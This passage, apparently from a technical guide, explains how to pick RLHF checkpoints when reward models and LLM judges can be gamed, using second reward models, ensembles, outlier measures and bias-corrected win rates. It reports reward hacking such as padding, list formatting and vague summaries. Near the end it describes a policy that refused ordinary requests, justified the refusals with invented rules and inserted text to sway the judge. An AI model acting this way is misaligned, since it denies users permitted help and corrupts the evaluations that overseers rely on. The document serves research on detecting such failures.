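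A team can build its second reward model on an open language model from another family, since few teams will pretrain one just for this. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

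In controlled experiments, Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. The gap in their preferences was widest at the start, narrowed, and stabilized about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. These results show that preference training doesn't fully remove the base model's influence. However, the tests scored only single words, so they don't show that the models would also disagree about padded or flattering answers.

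It makes sense to train the policy against a reward model from its own model family and take the second reward model from another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that policies can come out significantly worse when the reward model used in training has a base model of a different lineage from the policy. The second model isn't used for training, so this restriction doesn't apply to it. The paper's ranking includes open reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. However, Skywork has entries built on all three, and these may share preference data, so it's worth checking a candidate's preference data as well as its base model.

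### Why benchmark accuracy is a weak guide

The obvious way to choose among candidate reward models is by accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, meaning how often a model scores the preferred response highest. Most comparisons in the benchmark *RewardBench 2* have one good response among four, so guessing gets 25% on them. The best model in 2025 averaged 84.1%. But averages can hide serious weaknesses. A Gemma-based model that averaged 76.7% got only 37.2% on prompts with precise instructions, such as a ban on a certain letter.

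A proxy reward model's accuracy partly predicts the quality of the resulting policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

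Random flips are a mild kind of error, and the correlation is lower among reward models that people use. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 existing reward models, with three runs for each pair, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a mistake when the worse responses still score below the policy's average, because training won't push the policy toward those responses. This version usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation was also below 0.4.

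*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.37, for reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. A score that also checks the reasons reached 0.95. The models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a low correlation more likely. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) chose the metrics for their benchmark by running RLHF with different reward models and collecting human votes on the results. This at least ties the benchmark to the right outcome.

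All these experiments used the reward models to train policies, which requires properties that a model used only to score checkpoints can do without. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a policy's responses, the policy learns slowly, however accurately the model ranks them. Such a model could still rank checkpoints well if its scores were averaged over enough prompts. The low correlations therefore don't prove that accurate reward models are poor at scoring checkpoints. But they do show that accuracy on a fixed set misses much of what happens to a reward model's scores once the policy has changed, which also matters when scoring checkpoints.

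A better test uses comparisons that resemble the choice between checkpoints. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results best when the preferred response ranked near the top and the rejected one in the middle. Such comparisons are also harder. A late reward model by Bai and colleagues was 74% accurate on responses from their early models but 67% on responses from their RLHF policies. Testing a candidate on a hundred or so human comparisons between a middle and a late checkpoint of an earlier run will probably be more informative than checking its leaderboard rank.

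### After many selections

Choosing one of a dozen checkpoints optimizes only weakly against the second reward model. A team optimizes against it more strongly by using it to compare learning rates, KL penalties and data mixtures over dozens of runs.

Suppose the candidates' true quality and the second model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-scoring of 13 candidates will then score about 0.24 above the average, and half of that lead will be error. With 130 candidates, the lead is 0.37, of which 0.18 is error. Selection still helps in this case, but the winner's score overstates its quality by more as the number of candidates grows.

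Systematic errors are worse. If the second model scores bulleted lists too highly, a team that keeps whatever raises its score will gradually adopt training recipes that produce more lists. The team is then optimizing against the second model by hand, even though no gradient passes through it, and its score gradually becomes another proxy reward. This happens immediately if someone adds the score to the training reward or uses the second model's outputs to train the reward model for the next run.

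It helps to count the decisions a second model has influenced and to replace the model from time to time. The final candidates need a scorer that was not used to select them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

### What a falling or rising score shows

If the second model's score falls while the training reward model's score rises, by more than sampling noise can explain, at least one of the scores doesn't reflect the change in quality. The training reward model's score is more likely to be wrong, because training has been selecting for that model's errors. But late responses can also be unlike anything in the second model's training data. For example, a model trained on short chat answers might score a long, correct derivation too low. Reading some of the responses whose second scores fell most takes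 a few minutes, and unless they turn out to be good, the later checkpoints can be ruled out.

It also helps to plot scores separately for each type of prompt. Bai and colleagues trained policies that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training had pushed the harmlessness score to the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while the helpfulness score still had room to rise. An average over both kinds of prompt could easily have hidden this difference.

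A rising second score is weaker evidence. It may mean that the responses are improving, or that the two reward models share an error, and a small shared error can move the peak a long way. Take the invented example from the law of Gao and colleagues, where the gold reward is d(0.75 − 0.25 log d) and peaks at a KL distance of 55. Suppose the driver's score keeps rising in a straight line, as 0.75d. Its error is then 0.25d log d. If the second model shares a fraction f of this error, its score is

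d(0.75 − 0.25(1 − f) log d)

which peaks at log d = 3/(1 − f) − 1.

| Share of the driver's error | KL distance at the second score's peak | Share of the best gold gain kept there |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 | 100% |
| 10% | 106 | 93% |
| 20% | 245 | 53% |
| 25% | 403 | 0% |

If the two reward models share a quarter of their error, the second model's score keeps rising until the policy is no better than the reference model. That much overlap is realistic, since the T5 reward models with shared pretraining showed less than half of the gap that differently pretrained ones showed.

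The gap between the two models' scores gives an earlier warning than the peak in the second model's score. Even in the last row, the driver's score is twice the second model's when the gold reward peaks. It's therefore sensible to treat the checkpoint where the second score peaks as the latest candidate, and for any comparison by a judge or by people to include earlier checkpoints, back to where the gap began to widen.

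## Disagreement among reward models

A second reward model gives one gap per checkpoint. With four or five reward models, one can also measure how much their scores vary on each response. This spread is called ensemble disagreement, and it can be computed without human labels. Reward models trained on similar data should give similar scores to familiar kinds of response and different scores to responses unlike that data. A rise in disagreement during a run would then mean that the policy is producing responses whose scores are unreliable. Disagreement can reveal errors that differ between reward models, but not errors they share.

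### Building an ensemble and reading it

The ensemble that takes the least compute to build consists of several copies of one reward model, fine-tuned on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. Five members are probably enough. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member added little.

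The members' raw scores need calibrating first. Adapted to single responses, the formula from the previous section becomes

r_j(x, y) = (s_j(x, y) − m_j(x)) / τ_j

where s_j is the raw score from reward model j, m_j(x) is that model's average score for the reference model's responses to prompt x, and τ_j is its per-prompt standard deviation, as before. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract one overall average per model instead. They point out that this can leave a separate offset for each prompt, which then counts as disagreement. Subtracting m_j(x) removes most of the offset, provided that the average covers a dozen or so responses.

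The values of m_j and τ_j should stay fixed for the whole run. Recomputing τ_j from each checkpoint's own responses would partly cancel any growth in the spread. Even fixed values can't correct for a reward model whose scores level off near the top of its range. Its calibrated scores will fall behind the others' even if all the models rank the responses identically.

The disagreement on one response is the variance of its J calibrated scores around their mean r̄:

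D(x, y) = (1/J) · sum over j of (r_j(x, y) − r̄(x, y))²

Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and another 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 2.6. Both responses average 1.0, but the variance D is 0.02 for the first and 0.68 for the second.

Both the mean of D and its upper tail are worth recording at each checkpoint, because a new exploit usually appears on a few prompts first. For the tail, the cutoff is the value of D that 5% of the reference model's responses exceed, and the quantity to track is the share of each checkpoint's responses above it. Suppose D averages 0.10 at the start and the cutoff is 0.30. If 3% of responses then jump to 0.60, the mean rises only to 0.115, but the share above the cutoff rises from 5% to nearly 8%, or from 100 to about 157 out of 2,000 responses.

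Here is an invented log:

| Step | Mean calibrated score | Mean D | Responses above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.05 | 0.14 | 9% |
| 300 | 1.45 | 0.22 | 17% |
| 400 | 1.80 | 0.15 | 10% |

The rise in disagreement at step 300 is the kind of warning an ensemble can give. The fall at step 400 is harder to interpret, because the table would look the same whether the policy had stopped writing the disputed responses or had settled on a habit that all five reward models overrate.

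### Training on a cautious combination

An ensemble can also supply the training reward, in which case its scores have to be combined into one number. The main rules differ in how much they hold disagreement against a response. For the two responses above, they give:

| Rule | Scores close together | One score far above the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.30 |
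| Mean − λ · variance, with λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Averaging the ensemble's rewards lets the policy exploit a single faulty member, since one very high score raises the average. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but it can also penalize good responses that one member underrates. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean is a compromise between the two, but it requires choosing λ.

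*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained five small reward models on these labels, usually with 44 million parameters each, and varied only the seed. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the ensemble or single members. Because human labelers often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, the researchers repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

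With PPO and no KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty gave better final policies than the other methods, but some overoptimization remained. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed the remaining overoptimization without a noticeable loss in gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, and its final gold reward was considerably lower. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

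The researchers also recorded the variance among the five members during PPO. With clean labels, the variance started low and almost tripled when the policy trained on the mean, but rose only a little with the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold with the mean and about 20% with the penalty (λ = 0.1). Because the starting level depends on label quality, an alarm should track the change since step 0 instead of using a fixed threshold from another project.

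These figures also show why the ensemble that provides the reward should not also be used to detect overoptimization. Once the reward includes a penalty for variance, the policy learns to write responses on which the members agree. Low variance is then weaker evidence that the scores are right, because it is partly a result of the training. In this experiment the gold reward confirmed that the penalized policies were better, but a team without a gold reward would need scorers from outside the ensemble to know that. Using the minimum score as the reward has the same problem, because training then favors responses that no member scores low. The researchers also did not use the variance to pick a checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show how closely a rise in variance coincides with the peak in gold reward.

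### Errors that every member shares

All five ensemble members in that experiment started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied members make a better ensemble, using the T5 reward models described in the previous section. They compared five-member ensembles whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed with ones whose members also differed in pretraining.

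In best-of-n sampling with 3-billion-parameter reward models, Reddit summaries chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining beat the reference model's on 90% of posts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single reward model. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so these percentages may all be too high. PaLM 2, which had not seen that data, also ranked the ensemble with different pretraining first on summaries. On helpfulness, its judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n sampling, though both were better than single reward models.

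During reinforcement learning, the larger T5 model's score sometimes fell while the training objective was still rising. This happened most with single reward models and often with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. In ensembles whose members had different pretraining, it happened only when the members were the smallest size.

The choice of rule mattered less here. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The more cautious rules did slightly better only for summaries with the smaller reward models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the members' individual errors were larger. Cautious rules seem to help when the members are individually unreliable, which fits the earlier experiment, where flipping labels raised the variance among members and made the plain mean a poor choice.

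The minimum and median also require scores with a common zero for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues provided one by adding a small penalty to the training loss,

η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

which pulls the two scores in each comparison toward opposite sides of zero. For reward models that somebody else has already trained, subtracting m_j(x) does much the same job.

However varied the members were, some exploits succeeded against all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against an ensemble with different pretraining and against each member separately, then compared the responses with the preference data:

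- Only about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list format, whether labelers had preferred or rejected them. After training, the figure was roughly 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long with the ensemble, and their overlap with the original post doubled too. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
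- Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them, since a vague summary has less to get wrong. All the members rewarded this.

In each case, the average over five reward models was as easy to exploit as a single one. The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimization moves the policy. There, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

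The two papers reach different conclusions about how well ensembles work, probably in large part because their labels differ. The first used labels from a gold reward model, with random flips as the only noise. Random flips favor no particular kind of response, so they give the members no common bias to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the summarization and helpfulness tasks, and human labels contain consistent biases that every member can learn. Their less optimistic result is the better guide for a team that trains on human comparisons.

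### What the spread can and cannot measure

Afrin and Shihab work out how shared errors affect an ensemble. Their term "judge" covers reward models and prompted language models alike. Suppose that each of J judges gives a response its true quality plus an error, that the errors average zero with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error of the ensemble's mean is the average of the J errors. Its variance adds up J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by J²:

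variance of the mean's error = σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

True quality is the same in all J scores, so it cancels when they are compared, and only the errors create disagreement. For any response, the average of the squared errors equals the squared error of the mean plus D. Averaged over responses, the left side is σ², so

expected disagreement = σ² − variance of the mean's error = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

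The two quantities always add up to σ². With five judges and σ² = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the mean much less reliable while disagreement drops by three quarters. Someone who took low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would prefer the worse ensemble. Adding judges doesn't help much, since the variance of the mean's error can't go below ρσ². At ρ = 0.5, an unlimited number of judges would only reduce that variance from 0.60 to 0.50.

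When both ρ and σ² can vary, disagreement among the reward models doesn't determine the error variance of their mean. An expected disagreement of 0.64 is consistent with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2, which give the mean an error variance of 0.36, and also with σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.8, which give it an error variance of 3.36.

Optimization can exploit the error that remains in the mean. If the errors are normally distributed, the score of the highest-scoring of K responses overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. For K = 32, this limit is 1.6 at ρ = 0.2 and 2.4 at ρ = 0.8.

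One might hope that a cleverer statistic than the variance could detect shared error from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions. Write each score as

score from judge j = quality + offset of judge j + error of judge j

Adding any function h of the response to the quality and subtracting h from every judge's error changes the quality and the shared error, but leaves every score, and anything calculated from the scores, the same. (In the paper, h must average zero so that the errors stay centered.) We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the original or the altered description is true.

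The same argument applies to choosing between checkpoints. Suppose all five calibrated scores are 1.0 higher at step 400 than at step 200. Quality may have risen by 1.0 with no change in the errors, or it may have fallen by 0.5 while the policy learned to produce something that all five reward models overrate by 1.5. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check, or a justified assumption about how the errors arise.

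If a team measures its judges against one stronger reward model, any random error in that model's scores looks like an error common to all the judges. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the error in the judges' mean score had a true variance of 0.625, but the estimate was 1.626 when they used a standard with an error variance of 1. Using two standards and taking the covariance between the two sets of measured errors gave 0.623. This correction requires the two standards' errors to be independent of each other and of the judges' errors, which is hard to guarantee with learned models. Afrin and Shihab also compared two held-out reward models from different families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor standard for open-ended prompts.

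### Measurements on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured how independent the reward models in real ensembles are. For two small language models, with 360 million and 500 million parameters, they selected the best of 32 responses by the average score of one, two or four reward models. The four reward models came from three model families, and a separate Llama-based reward model stood in for true quality. Measured by the variance of the error in their average score, the four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent reward models. Going from one reward model to four reduced the overstatement of the selected response's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The selected responses improved less, with their shortfall from the best available response falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The experiment tested only one or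 two combinations of reward models at each ensemble size, so some of the difference may be due to which reward models were included.

A second test avoided that problem by trying all 31 combinations of five reward models. It also had a more reliable standard of correctness because it used grade-school math problems with known answers. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and only about 3% were correct. At least one of the 32 was correct for 37% of the 120 test problems. Choosing by the average score of all five reward models gave a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems. Using the minimum score or the uncertainty penalty gave 10.8% each, and using the single reward model that had done best on separate problems gave 7.5%. None of these differed reliably from the plain average.

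Together, the five reward models selected a correct solution for only 2.8 more problems per hundred than single reward models in general (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they still missed most of the correct solutions available. They also reduced the overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). Both tests show that the errors of real reward models overlap heavily, but because the tests selected from the output of fixed models, they don't show how the overlap changes as a policy trains.

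### Outliers inside a single reward model

Scores alone can't reveal an error that reward models share, so another approach is to look at what a reward model computes before it produces a score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such measure, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). It estimates how many of the policy's responses produce abnormal internal values in InfoRM, a specially trained reward model.

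InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256 of them, and calculates the score from this list. Its training loss penalizes the amount of information in the list, which encourages the model to keep what predicts human preferences and drop the rest. On test comparisons similar to its training data, InfoRM was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model.

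Computing MOP takes four steps:

1. Run responses from the reference model and from the checkpoint through InfoRM and save the list of numbers, z, for each.
2. From the reference model's responses, calculate the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
3. For each of the checkpoint's responses, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). This measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction, so a small shift counts for a lot where the reference model's responses hardly vary.
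4. Count the response as an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among reference responses. MOP is the share of outliers.

The cutoff in the last step comes from the chi-squared distribution, on the assumption that the lists for the reference model's responses are roughly normally distributed. For lists of 128 numbers, the squared distance averages 128 and the cutoff is about 168. Miao and colleagues filter out extreme reference responses to make the assumption more accurate. The result is worth checking on fresh responses from the reference model, for which MOP should be close to 1%.

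Across 15 datasets and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the responses that GPT-4 flagged as repetitive, overcautious or off-topic were consistently outliers, while most other responses from the trained policies were close to the reference model's. MOP was low early in training and rose sharply later in the runs that overoptimized. The method depends on InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation were not a reliable sign of bad responses.

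Miao and colleagues then used MOP to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy against an ordinary reward model. On both datasets they tried, the policy stopped early had a higher win rate than both a policy trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. The KL penalty was a reasonable baseline, since they had tuned its strength over eight values from 0.0001 to 1. These results are more direct evidence for choosing a checkpoint than the ensemble experiments, but they cover one policy model, and GPT-4 both judged the comparisons behind the win rates and flagged the bad responses that MOP was meant to detect.

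MOP could catch exploits that leave an ensemble in agreement, because it measures how far responses have moved from the reference model's rather than whether the scorers disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues had called for uncertainty measures that account for this distance. But MOP may also rise when training teaches the policy a better way to answer that the reference model never used, and it may miss padding that the reference model already produced fairly often.

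### Acting on high and low disagreement

If calibrated scores for a response are far apart, at least some of them must be wrong. High disagreement is therefore a good reason to save the checkpoint, score it by other means and read the responses with the largest D. It isn't enough reason to reject the checkpoint, because errors that differ between members largely cancel in the mean. In the table above, the ensembles with the most disagreement have the most accurate averages. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which a reward-model ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

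As with a second reward model, it matters which ensemble member disagrees with the others. An unusually high score from the member used to train the policy suggests that the policy is exploiting it, while an odd score from a member not used in training may only mean that this member is unreliable on the new kind of response.

Low disagreement suggests only that the policy is probably not exploiting a weakness peculiar to one member. It is not a reason to prefer a later checkpoint, and a fall in disagreement late in a run while the scores keep rising is suspicious. A quick check is to compare the policy's responses with the preferred responses in the preference data on simple features such as length, the share in list format and the amount of copying. This check would have revealed the jump from 8% to 50% in list-format answers, even with all five reward models in agreement. It can miss changes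 in features that nobody thought to count, so a checkpoint with low disagreement needs the same comparison by an outside judge or by people as any other candidate.

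## Win rates from LLM judges

When reward models can't settle whether later responses are better, a common next step is to ask a general-purpose language model. An LLM judge reads a prompt and two responses, then names the better one or declares a tie. It needs no preference data of its own and can follow written criteria. Comparing a checkpoint with a fixed opponent on every prompt gives a win rate:

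win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / number of prompts

A win rate also depends on the opponent, the judge, and the order, length and formatting of the two responses. Any of these can change it by more than the difference between two checkpoints.

### Opponent and prompts

The reference model is a natural first opponent because the win rate against it shows whether reinforcement learning has helped at all. But this win rate, like one computed from reward model scores, may hardly change between late checkpoints. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.4 improvement in score raises a checkpoint's win rate from 50% to 60% against an equal opponent, but only from 90% to 93% against a weak one. The previous release is usually a closer match, and a team will want to beat it anyway before shipping a new model.

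The previous checkpoint is a poor opponent when measuring a checkpoint's win rate. If each checkpoint writes slightly longer responses than the one before, a judge that favors length will choose the newer one every time, and the small wins will look like steady progress. It's better to use the same opponent for the whole run and compare checkpoints directly only when two or three candidates remain.

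The held-out prompts and stored responses from the second reward model's test can be reused here. The judge's version, instructions and temperature must stay the same for every checkpoint. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that providers sometimes change hosted models without notice, so it's safest to judge all the candidates within a few days and include an early checkpoint each time as a control.

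### Order and ties

Some judges favor the response they see first, and others favor the second. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. It was 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4.

A judge can show little position bias on average and still change many verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped, because flips toward the first response cancel flips toward the second. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on responses that contain advertising, swapping the order changed an average of 31% of verdicts across eight judges, and 24% for the most stable judge.

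The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in the tests by Norman and colleagues. However, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. Haiku chose the second response both times in 794 of these comparisons and the first both times in only one.

Random noise can't explain the highest rates at which judges reverse their verdicts when the order of the two responses is swapped. If a judge chooses a given response with probability p in either order, and its two verdicts are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. But *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed in a panel of four older open-weight models, so the order itself must have influenced the verdicts.

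The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Suppose a judge picks the first response regardless of content on 30% of prompts, and prefers the checkpoint 60% of the time on the rest. The checkpoint's win rate is 72% if its response always comes first and 42% if it always comes second. Using both orders and counting a tie as half a win gives 57%. This favors neither side, but it is closer to 50% than the 60% win rate on prompts judged by content. Awuni and colleagues point out that when the verdict changes with the order, recording a tie discards any real preference between the two responses.

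Reversals are most common between texts of similar quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had language models compare school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs farthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was consistent on 22% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their overall rankings matched the teachers' about equally well. A judge with many reversals can therefore still separate a good checkpoint from a bad one, though it may return mostly ties for neighboring checkpoints.

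A report of the win rate should include the share of ties. If each tie counts as half a win, a checkpoint with 15 wins, 5 losses and 80 ties has a win rate of 55%, the same as one with 55 wins and 45 losses. Leaving out the ties would raise the first checkpoint's win rate to 75%, even though the judge found no clear difference on 80 of the 100 prompts.

### Length and formatting

Padding is the most common symptom of overoptimization, so a judge that rewards length is likely to miss it. The evidence on current judges looks contradictory at first. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The bias score is the share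 of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Bias toward the longer response | Bias toward markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Both studies included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a correlation of 0.0025 in the first. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length, and those differences can hide a length bias. Soumik's pairs isolate the effect of padding, and his test is closer to what happens late in a training run.

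The last column compares markdown, with headings and lists, to plain prose with the same content. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This bias matters for checkpoint selection because reinforcement learning can change formatting substantially. For example, the policies trained by Eisenstein and colleagues began writing lists.

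Removing the markdown before judging takes care of most formatting. For length, one can fit a logistic model to the verdicts:

P(checkpoint wins) = σ(θ + γx)

Here x is the checkpoint's response length minus the opponent's, in standard deviations, and γ measures how strongly length influences the judge. The length-controlled win rate is σ(θ), the rate the model predicts for responses of equal length. If γ is 0.5, a checkpoint with a raw win rate of 60% and an average x of 0.2 has a controlled rate of about 58%. A later one with a raw rate of 68% and an average x of 1.2 has a controlled rate of about 54%, so the correction reverses their order.

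If γ is estimated from ordinary pairs, the correction can remove real differences in quality as well as bias, because some longer answers are better. Estimating γ from padded copies of the same responses avoids this.

### A judge from another family

Judges also tend to favor text from related models. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge responses from all four, with no model judging its own. They compared how each family's responses did under the related judge and under the other three. Measuring only how much more often a judge chose its own family than the others would have confused bias with quality. On that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased because Qwen's responses were the best of the four, and the Yi judge looked neutral because Yi's were the weakest. All four families did better under the related judge than under the others,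 by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as probable per token under that judge, and allowing for this familiarity reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

Other studies give mixed results. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favored their own responses and nine disfavored them. *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient toward related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers.

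A constant bonus for related text would raise every checkpoint's win rate by a similar amount and leave their order unchanged. But if the bonus depends on familiarity, it could grow as the policy relies more on stock phrases that a related judge can easily predict.

It is more dangerous for the judge to be connected to the reward. If the same language model labels the reward model's data and judges the checkpoints, training has already pushed the policy toward that model's errors. The judge should therefore come from a model family that wasn't used to build the policy or its reward, although the judge and the reward may still share some errors.

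### A rising score from a broken policy

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a judge's score can be badly misleading. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. Others, with 1.7 to 8 billion, were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before giving a score.

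The researchers used rewards from these judges to train three policies, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, by default without a KL penalty. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

With the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the gold score peaked and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy's gold score had dropped severely by the end. In a separate test with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't prevent the decline. A team could have used the gold judge to choose a checkpoint in these runs, since its score fell after peaking.

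With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a late version of the Llama policy and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusals with invented rules and added text meant to influence the judge. The gold judge gave such responses high scores, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest gold score would have meant keeping one of the worst. The judge still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times, including warnings about this pattern.

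The trick also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard, with a different judge, GPT-4.1. The benchmark's creative-writing section compares each model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on this section, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. These scores already include a correction for style, so controlling for length and formatting doesn't protect against this kind of exploit.

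The training judges' agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses didn't predict the outcome. The table gives it as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance, multiplied by 100:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peaked, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Peaked, then fell |
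| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Peaked, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, but the gold score fell with one and kept rising with the other. Even the judge with the highest agreement produced policies whose gold score fell.

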